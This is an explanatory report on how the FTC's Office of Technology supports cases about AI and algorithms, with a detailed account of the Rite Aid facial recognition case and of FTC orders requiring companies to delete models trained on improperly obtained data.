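# How the FTC's Office of Technology Supports AI and Algorithm Enforcement Cases

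## What does the Office of Technology do in an enforcement case?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices unfair business practices that hurt consumers or competition. Its Office of Technology is a small central team of engineers, data scientists, designers and researchers who help the agency's lawyers investigate companies, argue cases and write settlements. The FTC set up the office in February 2023 under its chief technologist, also called the chief technology officer. Lawyers in the FTC's bureaus, not the office, bring the cases, and the Bureau of Consumer Protection brings most of those about AI products or algorithms.

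### The law behind the cases

The main law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Congress founded the FTC in 1914 to deal with unfair methods of competition and added this ban in 1938, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Section 5 doesn't mention algorithms, so the agency has to apply the existing bans on deception and unfairness to each new technology.

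A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead. A related rule, substantiation, requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. A firm that advertises 98% accuracy without ever having measured it violates this rule even if the figure turns out to be right.

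A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. Because the company need not have said anything false, unfairness is well suited to cases where an algorithm harms people who never saw an advertisement for it, such as the shoppers whom Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged as shoplifters. How much injury the FTC must prove is disputed. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* recounts that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented from a 2024 case against an AI writing tool partly because unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury.

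The FTC can send a company a civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena and requires the company to provide documents, data and written answers. It can do this well before it decides whether to sue. Many cases then end in a consent order, a binding settlement that avoids a trial and in which the company usually admits no wrongdoing. A company that later breaks the order can face civil penalties. Both the demand and the order need precise technical wording, because otherwise a company can answer the wrong question or comply with the order while changing very little.

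### Why the FTC wanted its own engineers

For a long time, FTC staff relied on other agencies for technical expertise. In the 1930s, when ads for dubious health products filled the radio, they asked advertisers for copies of the ads and for product samples and formulas, and consulted the Food and Drug Administration and the Public Health Service for a scientific opinion. Stephanie Nguyen, the office's first head, described this history in *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, the post in which she announced the new team.

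By the 2010s the FTC had its own technologists, but they were scattered across the agency. It had a chief technologist by 2012. In 2015 the Bureau of Consumer Protection replaced its Mobile Technology Unit with an Office of Technology Research and Investigation, as eWeek reported in *FTC Expands Its Technology Investigations Office to Protect Consumers*. The bureau's privacy division and the Technology Enforcement Division on the antitrust side also had technical staff. Digiday reported that Erie Meyer, an earlier chief technologist, was already promising to move away from a "legalistic approach" and bring privacy engineers, designers and financial analysts into investigations.

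Nguyen argued for a central office mostly because technology had spread through so many industries that the FTC could no longer rely on finding experts one case at a time. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* that with its own experts, the agency would not have to depend on the companies under scrutiny to explain their products. Narechania's argument is probably the better one for enforcement, since the company is often the only party that knows how its system works.

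The commissioners approved the office 4–0, according to the FTC's press release. Nguyen had become chief technology officer in October 2022, after working as a research scientist at MIT and in the White House's US Digital Service (Edwards, 2023, *FTC Creates Office of Technology*). She told Popular Science that she would hire about 12 people, roughly doubling the agency's number of technologists. FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology* reported the same increase. She was looking for software and security engineers, data scientists, AI experts, interface designers and people who knew the online advertising business. In an interview for Marketplace's *How the FTC’s new technology office will regulate Big Tech* (2023), she said she also wanted people who could explain complex systems to non-experts and pick the key facts out of dense documents.

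By June 2024 the office had "about a dozen" people, according to *The Great Doing* (Nguyen, 2024), a keynote at a computer science conference in Rio de Janeiro. This seems to be the latest headcount for the office that anyone at the FTC has given publicly. The FTC's staffing history lists 1,292 full-time equivalents for fiscal year 2024, so the office made up about 1% of the agency. Its staff included a software engineer who had built an anonymous web browser for the iPhone, a data journalist who had covered algorithmic discrimination and a mathematician who had specialised in advertising technology.

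The FTC planned to enlarge the office in fiscal year 2025 and rely less on outside consultants, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It is unclear whether that happened. The agency's total staff fell to 1,225 in 2025, and in the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* the new leadership asked Congress to fund only 1,100 positions, 15% below the January 2025 headcount. A year later it asked for 1,183.

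### From first suspicion to final order

The FTC says little in public about ongoing investigations, and Nguyen declined to discuss particular matters with Marketplace. Outsiders have to infer the office's methods from the agency's general descriptions, Nguyen's remarks, and a guide she wrote with three other former federal technologists after leaving. That guide, *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), explains to state agencies how to use technical staff. Its accompanying template, Georgetown Law's *Working with Technologists at [Insert Agency / Organization]* (2025), includes a table of tasks for each stage of a case. The four led or advised technical teams at the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department, so the table is well informed, but it is advice to states and not a record of what the FTC did.

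A case may begin with a suspicion, raised by a complaint or a news story about what a product seems to be doing. In the Georgetown Law table, technologists at this stage check whether the alleged practice is technically plausible and whether companies currently use it. They can do this using public material such as privacy policies, marketing and published documentation for programmers. The only evidence from the FTC is a statement about process. Nguyen told Marketplace that the office had to set up "core triage points" on casework with the consumer protection and competition bureaus.

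**The demand for information.** There is good evidence of the office's own role at this stage. Nguyen said in the same interview that "we draft specifications" in civil investigative demands, and that the technologists then help the attorneys understand the responses. In her example of a company that sets prices by algorithm, the FTC might ask how the company develops and uses its pricing models, and ask for the inputs, variables and parameters.

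A lawyer who asks for "documents about accuracy" may get a slide deck. An engineer would know to ask for the log of every prediction the system made in a given month, with its confidence score and the model version. According to the Georgetown Law table, a vague request gives the company room to withhold key information, and an over-broad one burdens it for no purpose. If a company claims that extracting part of a data set is too much work, the table recommends requesting the whole set.

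In its launch announcement, the FTC gave the office the job of "assisting in the review and analysis of data and documents" from investigations, but didn't elaborate. Nguyen mentioned reading code among the skills she was hiring for, which suggests that code review was part of the plan but doesn't establish that the office reviewed code in any given case. According to the Georgetown Law table, technologists read source code, system diagrams and database layouts, work out how an algorithm behaves or where data is stored, and look for gaps in the company's answers. They also help lawyers prepare to question the company's engineers under oath.

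In May 2025 the FTC asked for $3.2 million for cloud storage and computing because its own machines could not meet the needs of current investigations and its data was growing by 15% a year. The request was for the agency's casework generally, not for the Office of Technology.

**Checking the product against its claims.** In her founding post for the FTC, Nguyen promised that the office would dissect claims about AI products to see whether they were "oozing with snake oil". In 2024 she said lawyers commonly called on the team to work out whether claims were inaccurate. One of her examples was companies' long-standing claim that hashing makes data anonymous. Hashing runs an email address or similar detail through a formula to produce a string of characters. The same address put through the same formula always gives the same string, so a company can still use the string to track one person.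 Someone who knows how hashing works can tell that the claim is false without testing the product.

Running and measuring the product is the least documented step. The Georgetown Law table includes tests of function, performance and bias, but the launch announcement and the founding post contain nothing about such tests. In *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm*, a post on its technology blog, the FTC told companies that its staff "can analyze" whether AI tools violate people's privacy or are open to attacks that expose personal data. That statement only describes what FTC staff in general are able to do.

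**Court.** The work changes again if a case does not settle. Nguyen included "litigated cases" with investigations in the office's top priority, but did not say what the technologists would do in them. The state guide's suggestions include drafting the technical parts of a complaint, making diagrams for a judge and finding weak points in the other side's technical testimony.

The FTC also gave the office a part in "the creation of effective remedies", the changes that a settlement or judgment forces on a company. The Georgetown Law table describes this work as turning a vague goal such as "improve transparency" into concrete technical commitments. A 2022 case against Twitter, from before the office existed, illustrates the difference. Twitter had to pay $150 million because it had let advertisers target people using phone numbers and email addresses that it had collected for security. According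 to the FTC's *Technology is at an Inflection Point* (2025), agency staff drafted a term for the order that required forms of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password) that would keep the company from reusing security data for other purposes. That term is more concrete than an instruction to respect users' security data, because an engineer can build what it requires and an outside assessor can check whether it is there.

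### Who did the work?

*Technology is at an Inflection Point* lists the FTC's technology work from June 2021 to January 2025, including the ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition and Operation AI Comply, a group of cases on deceptive AI claims. Not everything on the list is the Office of Technology's achievement, although the opening paragraphs are about the office. The list begins about twenty months before the office existed, and in the post introducing it, the FTC said that "staff across the agency" had contributed to these advances. A footnote defined them as technologists, investigators, attorneys, economists and analysts.

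The FTC's (2025) companion list on AI supports the same conclusion. It puts Rite Aid and the AI sweep under enforcement, as agency actions, and the creation of the Office of Technology under research. Neither list is a careful record. One includes the cases against the companies Evolv and IntelliVision in Operation AI Comply, and the other describes them as similar cases outside the sweep.

The rest of the record on Rite Aid doesn't show what part, if any, the Office of Technology played either. In its press release on the case, the FTC named only attorneys from the Bureau of Consumer Protection. When Nguyen described the case in 2024, she credited "the agency", though she had good reason to mention her own team.

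The closest thing to a credit on named cases is in Nguyen's founding post, where she wrote that "we are helping the agency", for instance by requiring companies to adopt phishing-resistant login protection and publish a schedule for deleting data. Her footnotes for these examples lead to orders in two non-AI cases, against Drizly, an alcohol delivery firm, and Chegg, an education company. Both orders became final in January 2023, a month before the FTC announced the office, so "we" must mean the technologists who were already at the agency.

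An engineer on a case team also doesn't have to come from the office. When the office published a staff report on technical capacity in 2024, the FTC thanked technologists and practitioners across the agency, including people in all three bureaus, the privacy division and a separate group for litigation technology. But the agency wrote in its January 2025 list that its in-house experts "work directly with attorneys" in the consumer protection and competition bureaus. The office therefore probably helped with some of the AI cases that the FTC brought after early 2023, though the public record does not establish which ones or what it did on them.

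### The office since 2025

Jake Denton became chief technology officer in February 2025, after Nguyen left. By May 2026, the FTC listed Ian Mason as acting chief on its leadership list. The stated job is the same, and the FTC still puts support for law enforcement investigations first in its website's description of the office.

The Office of Technology's standing inside the agency is harder to judge. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FTC (2026) named four components that carry out its work, but not the Office of Technology. It also left out the General Counsel's office, which its April 2026 budget request grouped with the Office of Technology as a support office. The omission probably reflects that supporting role more than a demotion.

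The FTC has also removed some staff posts on AI from its website. This makes it even harder to assign credit, because such posts are one of the few places that name the agency's technologists. *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm*, which uses Rite Aid and other cases as lessons for companies, ends with the FTC's thanks to seven contributors, including Nguyen and Samuel Levine, who directed the Bureau of Consumer Protection.

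## How did the FTC show that Rite Aid's facial recognition was harming shoppers?

The FTC reviewed records from Rite Aid's facial recognition system and found thousands of match alerts that were very likely wrong. It then connected similar alerts to shoppers whom staff had followed, searched or ordered out of stores. The FTC (2023) filed both its complaint and a proposed settlement on December 19, 2023. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no judge tested the evidence. No public document shows whether the Office of Technology contributed to the analysis.

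### From a watchlist photo to a phone alert

Rite Aid, a drugstore chain with about 2,000 stores, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to keep out suspected shoplifters. Each entry in its watchlist, called an enrollment, held a person's image and, where staff knew them, the person's name, year of birth and alleged offense. Staff took the images from security cameras or mobile phones, and sometimes photographed a driver's license. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

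Cameras tried to capture a live image of everyone who entered or walked through the store. The software compared each image with the enrollment images and produced a confidence score, with higher scores indicating a stronger match. When the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the software sent a match alert to employees' phones.

The alert generally contained both images and an instruction. For most enrollments the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant employees should go up to the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Other instructions were to observe the shopper, escort a patient to the pharmacy, or call 911. Rite Aid told employees to follow the instruction if they believed the match. But the alerts generally left out the confidence score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that barely passed the threshold.

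A match with a high confidence score can still be wrong. *Remarks of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2023) describes a Detroit teenager whom a skating rink turned away because its system had matched her, "with 97% confidence", to someone who had been in a fight there. She had never been to the rink. The score reflects how similar two images are, but the chance that an alert is right also depends on how many of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist.

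### Why most alerts can be false when errors are rare

Suppose 10,000 people visit a hypothetical store in a month and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognizes 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 people. Staff therefore get about 109 alerts, of which 9, or about 8%, are correct. If 1,000 of the visitors were on the watchlist, the same system would produce 900 correct alerts and 90 false ones.

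A longer watchlist also gives the software more faces to confuse a shopper with, so the push for enrollments probably led to more false matches. Rite Aid did not know how many more because, according to the FTC, it got no accuracy test results from either of its two vendors and did not measure the false alert rate during its pilot. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification.

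### Finding the false alerts

The most direct evidence came from Rite Aid's own employees. The company's later system let them mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded thousands of false positives. But they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, and Rite Aid had never trained them to compare faces. Their records also missed the errors most likely to do harm, because an employee who believed a false match wouldn't mark it as bad. The FTC therefore also looked for alerts that were implausible regardless of what the employee had thought.

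In the same eight months, over 5,000 alerts came from stores more than 100 miles from the store that had made the enrollment. This suggests false matches, since most people shop near where they live and Rite Aid's employees complained about false alerts from faraway enrollments. But a shoplifter can travel 100 miles, so distance doesn't prove that any single alert was false, and the count leaves out false alerts from closer stores. The complaint doesn't give the total number of alerts for the eight months, but its figures for one enrollment from the Bronx imply more than 20,000 alerts overall between mid-May and July 2020 alone, so the distant alerts were probably well under a quarter of the total.

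More than 2,000 of Rite Aid's alerts were for the same enrollment as another alert so close in time and so far away that one person could not plausibly have caused both. This is the FTC's best evidence because at least one alert in each pair must be false, whoever the shoppers were. The evidence doesn't show which one, so 2,000 is not a count of false alerts.

The FTC also didn't define how short a time was too short. In its example, an enrollment from Los Angeles set off over 30 alerts in New York and Philadelphia, each within 24 hours of an alert in California. Someone could fly across the country in that time, but it's hard to believe that anyone did so repeatedly between February and July 2020, when few people were flying.

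In one five-day period, a single enrollment set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores across the country. That is about one alert every eight minutes, day and night, so nearly all of them must have been false. But the FTC presumably chose this enrollment because it was so bad, so it is weak evidence of how the system performed with a good photo. Similarly, the Bronx enrollment set off over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

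None of this evidence gives an error rate, and Rite Aid had not kept the records needed to calculate one. Most of the figures also come from the last eight months of a program that ran for about eight years. The FTC did not need an error rate because its legal claim was that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable harm.

### What staff did with the alerts

Rite Aid instructed employees to call out the enrolled person's name before asking a shopper to leave. By July 2020 most enrollments had no first or last name, which made this impossible. Employees recorded asking people to leave thousands of times because of alerts for nameless enrollments. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe a shopper or provide customer service, employees recorded asking the shopper to leave more often than they recorded observing.

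The FTC took its accounts of individual harm largely from shoppers' complaints to Rite Aid. Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distraught. In another case, which Rite Aid investigated itself, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to an image they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC did not say in its complaint how many people employees confronted by mistake, only that there were "numerous" instances.

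These incidents provided the substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires. Shoppers could hardly avoid the injury, since Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and ordered employees to keep it secret. The claim also requires that the harm not be outweighed by benefits. The FTC's discussion of injury asserts this in one sentence, without estimating how much theft the system prevented.

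The FTC had better evidence that Rite Aid could have foreseen the problem. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". One vendor had warned that an enrollment without a good photo was "not useful", yet Rite Aid kept enrolling blurry and badly lit images. An executive told a vendor that one enrollment had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day staff uploaded it.

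### The evidence on race and sex

The Rite Aid case was the FTC's first Section 5 case over alleged algorithmic bias, according to Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*. In the complaint, the FTC used proxies for shoppers' race and sex and included no test of the software on photos of people whose race and sex were known.

Alerts with low confidence scores were more likely to be false, and the FTC compared scores by neighborhood and by the name on the enrollment to look for differences by race and sex. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low scores than alerts in areas where White people were the largest group. Alerts for typically feminine names were also more likely to have low scores than alerts for typically masculine ones.

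Both stand-ins are rough. The largest group in a neighborhood may be well under half of its residents, and Rite Aid favored stores along public transportation routes, where many customers may come from other neighborhoods. The name belongs to the enrolled person, not the shopper the system flagged, and most enrollments had no full name. The complaint doesn't give the size of either gap. Poor lighting or worse cameras in some stores could have lowered the scores there even if the software worked equally well on all faces. That doubt matters less for the legal claim than for the science, because a shopper whom staff wrongly throw out is harmed whatever caused the error.

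In its press release, the FTC stated the finding more strongly, saying that the technology was more likely to generate false positives in stores in plurality-Black and Asian communities. The only support for this in the complaint is the confidence scores. The complaint does not compare scores for plurality-Latino areas, so the claim that Latino shoppers were especially likely to be harmed is based mainly on where Rite Aid installed the system.

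About 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in plurality-White areas, but about 60 percent of the stores that used facial recognition were in plurality non-White areas. A store in a plurality non-White area was therefore about six times as likely to have the system as one in a plurality-White area.

Rite Aid gave priority to what it called "urban" areas, which could explain much of the gap without any intent to target people by race. The FTC alleged only that the company never considered the effect. But urban location can't explain the whole gap, because the system was also unevenly spread within cities. According to Gizmodo Australia, Reuters reporters visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found the system in 33, with stores in poorer areas nearly three times as likely to have it as those in richer ones. Differences in theft might account for some of that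 difference.

### What the order required

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores, in its pharmacies or online. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete all the consumer photos and videos it had used or collected for the old system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and to confirm this to the FTC under oath. The deletion requirement is an example of algorithmic disgorgement. Within 60 days, the company also had to identify the third parties that had received such material, tell them to delete it and demand written confirmation. Government bodies were exempt, so the police could keep any images Rite Aid had given them.

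Much of the order concerns biometric security systems that Rite Aid might use later, such as voice recognition, or facial recognition once the ban had ended. Before deploying one, and at least once a year afterwards, Rite Aid would have to test it under realistic conditions on people who had consented. The test would have to find the error rate by checking the system's results against other evidence, such as identity documents, and measure whether that rate varied with race, sex, age or disability. A test like this in 2012 would have measured the errors that the FTC instead had to infer from distances and names.

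Other terms match particular failures in the complaint:

- Rite Aid must record, for every alert, whether it was wrong and what staff did about it.
- At least monthly, it must look for enrollments with two or more false alerts and remove them. This rule would have retired the Bronx photo within weeks.
- Staff training must cover automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over their own judgment.
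- Rite Aid must notify people in writing when it enrolls them or takes harmful action against them because of an alert, unless safety or the nature of the incident prevents it.

The order requires Rite Aid to have scientific evidence that a system's outputs, including its alerts, are "likely to be accurate", but it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require Rite Aid to show staff the confidence score. On a plain reading, the system in the invented example would fail the accuracy standard, because about 92% of its alerts are false even though it wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary shoppers. Rite Aid would also have to stop using a system if it had reason to believe that errors could cause substantial injury and it could not promptly fix the problem.

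### A baseline or a limited pilot?

Bedoya called the order "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like", according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*. Two months later, in State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* (2024), he said the FTC would be "very interested in applying it" to other companies whose algorithms could substantially injure people. But the order binds only Rite Aid, and its terms came from a settlement, so another company could still argue in court that Section 5 requires less.

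Rite Aid replied that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. It said they concerned a pilot program in a limited number of stores and that it had stopped using the technology before the FTC's investigation began. It did not dispute any particular figure. The Reuters investigation described in *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores* (Dastin, 2020) found the system in 200 stores, less than a tenth of the chain, so "limited" is defensible. Calling the program a "pilot" is much harder to defend, because it lasted about eight years and, according to the complaint, Rite Aid had expanded it after an actual pilot in a small number of stores. Fortune (2023) reported that Rite Aid gave up the technology in July 2020 because of the Reuters investigation.

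### What became of the order

Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when it settled, so the order needed approval from both the bankruptcy court and the federal district court. The district judge entered the settlement on February 26, 2024, and the Commission issued its own order on March 5, replacing a 2010 order on data security, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The new order took effect when the FTC published it on its website, presumably on or soon after March 5. The deletion deadlines would then have fallen in late April and early May 2024, and the ban would run until about March 2029. The order as a whole lasts at least twenty years. It does not require anyone to publish Rite Aid's sworn statement about the deletion.

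Rite Aid came out of bankruptcy around the start of September 2024 and filed again in May 2025, according to ElevenFlo, a company that tracks bankruptcy cases. It closed its last 89 stores in October 2025, according to *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (Bacon, 2025). The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey closed the bankruptcy cases of both companies bound by the FTC's order, Rite Aid Corporation and Rite Aid Hdqtrs. Corp., in its *Order Granting Debtors’ Motion for Final Decree* (2025). The plan for winding up the business took effect on December 31, 2025, according to New Rite Aid's *Notice of (I) Entry of Order*. Neither document mentions the FTC's order.

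The order probably still stands, but there are no Rite Aid stores left for it to apply to. It also covers the two companies' "successors and assigns", but it is unclear whether that includes any of the chains that bought Rite Aid's pharmacy assets. The ban probably changed little, since Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020 and went out of business about nineteen months after the order took effect.

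## When can the FTC make a company delete an algorithm?

The FTC has required companies to delete algorithms they built from data they obtained, kept or used illegally. All of these companies accepted the requirement in a settlement except Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt and never answered the FTC's complaint. It is therefore uncertain whether a court would impose deletion on a company that fought it.

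Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion. Disgorgement usually means giving up profits made by breaking the law, but here the company gives up a model. A fine or an order to delete only data lets the company keep using the model. A company that only has to delete a model can build a new one from lawful data and stay in the same business. A ban on a use, such as Rite Aid's five-year ban on facial recognition, applies even to a system built entirely from lawful data.

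Drafting remedies is part of the Office of Technology's job, but the first three of these orders predate the office, and the public record doesn't show who drafted the later ones.

### What a company keeps if it deletes only the data

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it gives good answers on a set of examples. After training, the model can run without those examples, so a company could delete every photo it used to train a face recognition model and the model would work just as well.

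The law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company in this position should be able to keep the model. For years the FTC had in effect allowed it. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, pointed to Google, which had paid $170 million over children's data, and Facebook, which had paid $5 billion over privacy claims. Neither company had to give up its algorithms, as JOLT Digest recounts. In a statement quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, Chopra welcomed the Everalbum order as a "course correction" because it made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

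### From Cambridge Analytica to Avast

Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm, wanted personality profiles of American voters. Noah Phillips, then a commissioner, set out the facts in the *Opinion of the Commission*. A Facebook app promised users it would not download their names or other identifying details, then collected their Facebook IDs. The app's developer used survey answers and "likes" from about 250,000 to 270,000 users to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. The algorithm could then score those users' friends, 50 to 65 million people, most of whom had never seen the survey.

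The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave the firm ten days from the order's effective date to delete the Facebook data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came even partly from that data. The firm had to confirm this in a sworn statement within 30 days of the effective date.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, which about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company told users that face recognition was off unless they turned it on, but for most of them it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off until April 2019. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them until at least October 2019. It used millions of faces from users' photos to develop its own face recognition technology, which it later sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

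The order became final in May 2021. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and 90 days to delete its models and the face embeddings (strings of numbers that describe a face) of users who hadn't consented to them. It did not have to pay anything. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought this was probably the first order to require deletion of work product, but the Cambridge Analytica order had already done so.

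The next case, against WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, was the first to use the remedy for children's privacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. WW and Kurbo had collected health information from children as young as eight without doing this properly, and had kept it indefinitely.

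The companies paid $1.5 million and had 30 days to delete the data unless parents consented to its use, according to the FTC. They had 90 days to delete any models developed even partly from that data, as *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports. A federal court approved the order in March 2022.

The FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to every customer's videos before September 2017. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development. Ring had 30 days to delete the recordings and 90 days, until mid-September 2023, to delete models built from that work. Ring also paid $5.8 million, according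 to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023).

Amazon settled a case about its Alexa voice assistant at the same time. The FTC alleged that Amazon's handling of children's data violated COPPA, and the settlement included a $25 million penalty, according to SafeWise's *What Amazon’s FTC Settlement Means if You Love Ring and Alexa*. Amazon had to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice recordings and location data, and could not use that data to train its algorithms, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023). As WilmerHale describes it, the settlement restricts training but does not order Amazon to delete existing models.

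The FTC includes Edmodo and Avast among the companies that had to delete models or algorithms. Edmodo, an education platform, settled in 2023 over children's data it had collected without proper consent. Avast, an antivirus company, settled in 2024 over selling the browsing data of users whose privacy it had promised to protect.

That list, from January 2025, also names Alexa, WW/Kurbo and Ring. The FTC's companion list on AI, from the same month, replaces Alexa with Everalbum and describes the group as companies the FTC had prohibited from training AI models on "ill-gotten data". Both lists start in June 2021, a month after the Everalbum order became final, so the first list is more accurate in omitting Everalbum. But Alexa seems to fit better on the AI list, which omits it. Neither of these lists includes Rite Aid, although its order also requires the deletion of models.

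### Which models does the wording cover?

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum defines "Affected Work Product" as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that the company collected from users of the Ever app. Biometric information includes any image of an identifiable person's face.

Everalbum clearly had to delete any model trained directly on users' photos, even if most of the training images came from elsewhere. It had built four training sets by mixing users' faces with public data. It discarded the technology it developed with the first two, sent the technology from the third to a government agency for accuracy testing, and used the technology from the fourth in Ever and in Paravision's products.

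For the fourth training set, Everalbum used only faces from accounts where the user had turned on face recognition. The order still covers the model trained on that set. Everalbum could keep the face embeddings of users who consented, but the order has no similar exception for models. The lack of an exception is less harsh given that users who clicked yes on the pop-up had agreed only to automatic albums of themselves and their friends, which is hardly consent to training a product for other businesses.

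Suppose the company makes a new version of the model by copying the old one's parameters and continuing to train on photos it has licensed. The new version was never trained on users' photos, but it starts from what the old one learned from them. It is unclear from the order's wording whether the company developed the new version "using" those photos. It probably did, since otherwise the company could escape the order with one more round of training. The Cambridge Analytica wording is better here because it covers anything that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. It is even less clear what happens if the company used the old model only to sort or label properly obtained photos for a new one.

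If 10,000 of a model's billion training images, or 0.001%, came from Ever users, the company would have to delete the whole model, because the FTC's order sets no minimum share. It's unclear whether the FTC would insist on this, and whether a judge would enforce it.

The Ring order is less strict, covering only models that Ring has identified, or reasonably could identify, as products of the annotated recordings. Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible", as long as its chief executive named the model and explained the problem under oath. Erasing a file is rarely infeasible, so this exception is presumably for models that are closely integrated with other systems. The limit to identifiable models seems to be the greater weakness, because a company with poor records of its training data may have to delete less.

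### Getting the data out of a model

Deleting the whole model is the simplest option and is what the orders literally require. The company has to find every copy, including backups and copies that customers are running. It can then train a replacement without the tainted data.

Paravision, Everalbum's successor, seems to have done this. In a May 2022 compliance report, it wrote that it trained the technology it sells only on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images from foreign suppliers whose contracts require them to get consent.

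Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Model Disgorgement* that retraining from scratch after every deletion request isn't viable for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It costs too much, and the new model may behave differently enough to disrupt software that depends on it. They all worked for Amazon, which settled the Ring and Alexa cases that year. Their argument is weaker for an FTC order, which a company faces once, than for a stream of individual requests.

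A company can prepare for deletion by training its model in separable parts. It splits its data into groups, trains a small model on each group, and combines the results. If one group turns out to be tainted, the company drops or retrains only the small model that used it, which completely removes that data's influence. In one set of image classification tests that Achille and colleagues cite, removing a sample this way took as little as 0.3% of the time needed for a full retraining, but the system made more errors. The method fails if the tainted data is spread across every group, and a company can't apply it to a model already trained as a single block.

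Companies that did not prepare for deletion can try approximate unlearning, in which engineers estimate how the unwanted examples changed the model's parameters and try to reverse that change. They can then say only that little influence probably remains, and Achille and colleagues report that common ways of estimating influence break down on large neural networks. A related method, differential privacy, adds noise during training so that no single example has much effect. But the guarantee weakens as the group of examples grows, so it would have helped little with Everalbum's millions of faces.

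Another idea is to generate artificial data from the original data, then train a new model only on the artificial data. When Achille and colleagues tried this on pictures of flowers, the new model was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the real pictures.

Unlearning probably wouldn't satisfy an order like Everalbum's even if it worked perfectly, because the company would still have developed the edited model partly from users' photos. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about copyright, that a developer would still be liable for the earlier copying even if unlearning made the model's outputs identical to those of a clean model. A model with separable parts would fit such an order better, though a strict reader could say that the combined system was itself developed "in part" from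 the data.

### Why the FTC relies on sworn statements

Outsiders can't see whether a company has kept a copy of a deleted file, and they can't get a list of a model's training data by inspecting the model. Testing the model's outputs is of limited help, because a model can produce something similar to a person's data without having been trained on it. Comparing the old model with its replacement is also inconclusive, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently.

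The FTC makes companies confirm deletion under penalty of perjury. The penalty gives an executive a personal reason not to lie, but it does little about honest mistakes, such as a forgotten backup. The FTC can also demand further reports and records, and interview staff who agree to talk.

Paravision's public compliance report covers the deletion in a single sentence, which states that the company had submitted its sworn statements on time. It doesn't identify the models or explain how the company found all the copies. The sworn statements might contain more, but the order required details only about material that the company was keeping for legal reasons. If the order had also required Paravision to hand over training records and a list of model versions, FTC engineers would have had something to check.

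### Would a court impose it?

The FTC bases deletion orders on its power to make a company stop an unfair or deceptive practice. In the Cambridge Analytica opinion, Phillips cited Supreme Court decisions that let the agency write an order broad enough to prevent practices similar to the one it found. He described the deletion clause but did not separately argue why this power extends to algorithms. The order is a weak precedent because nobody opposed it and the Commission issued it without going to court.

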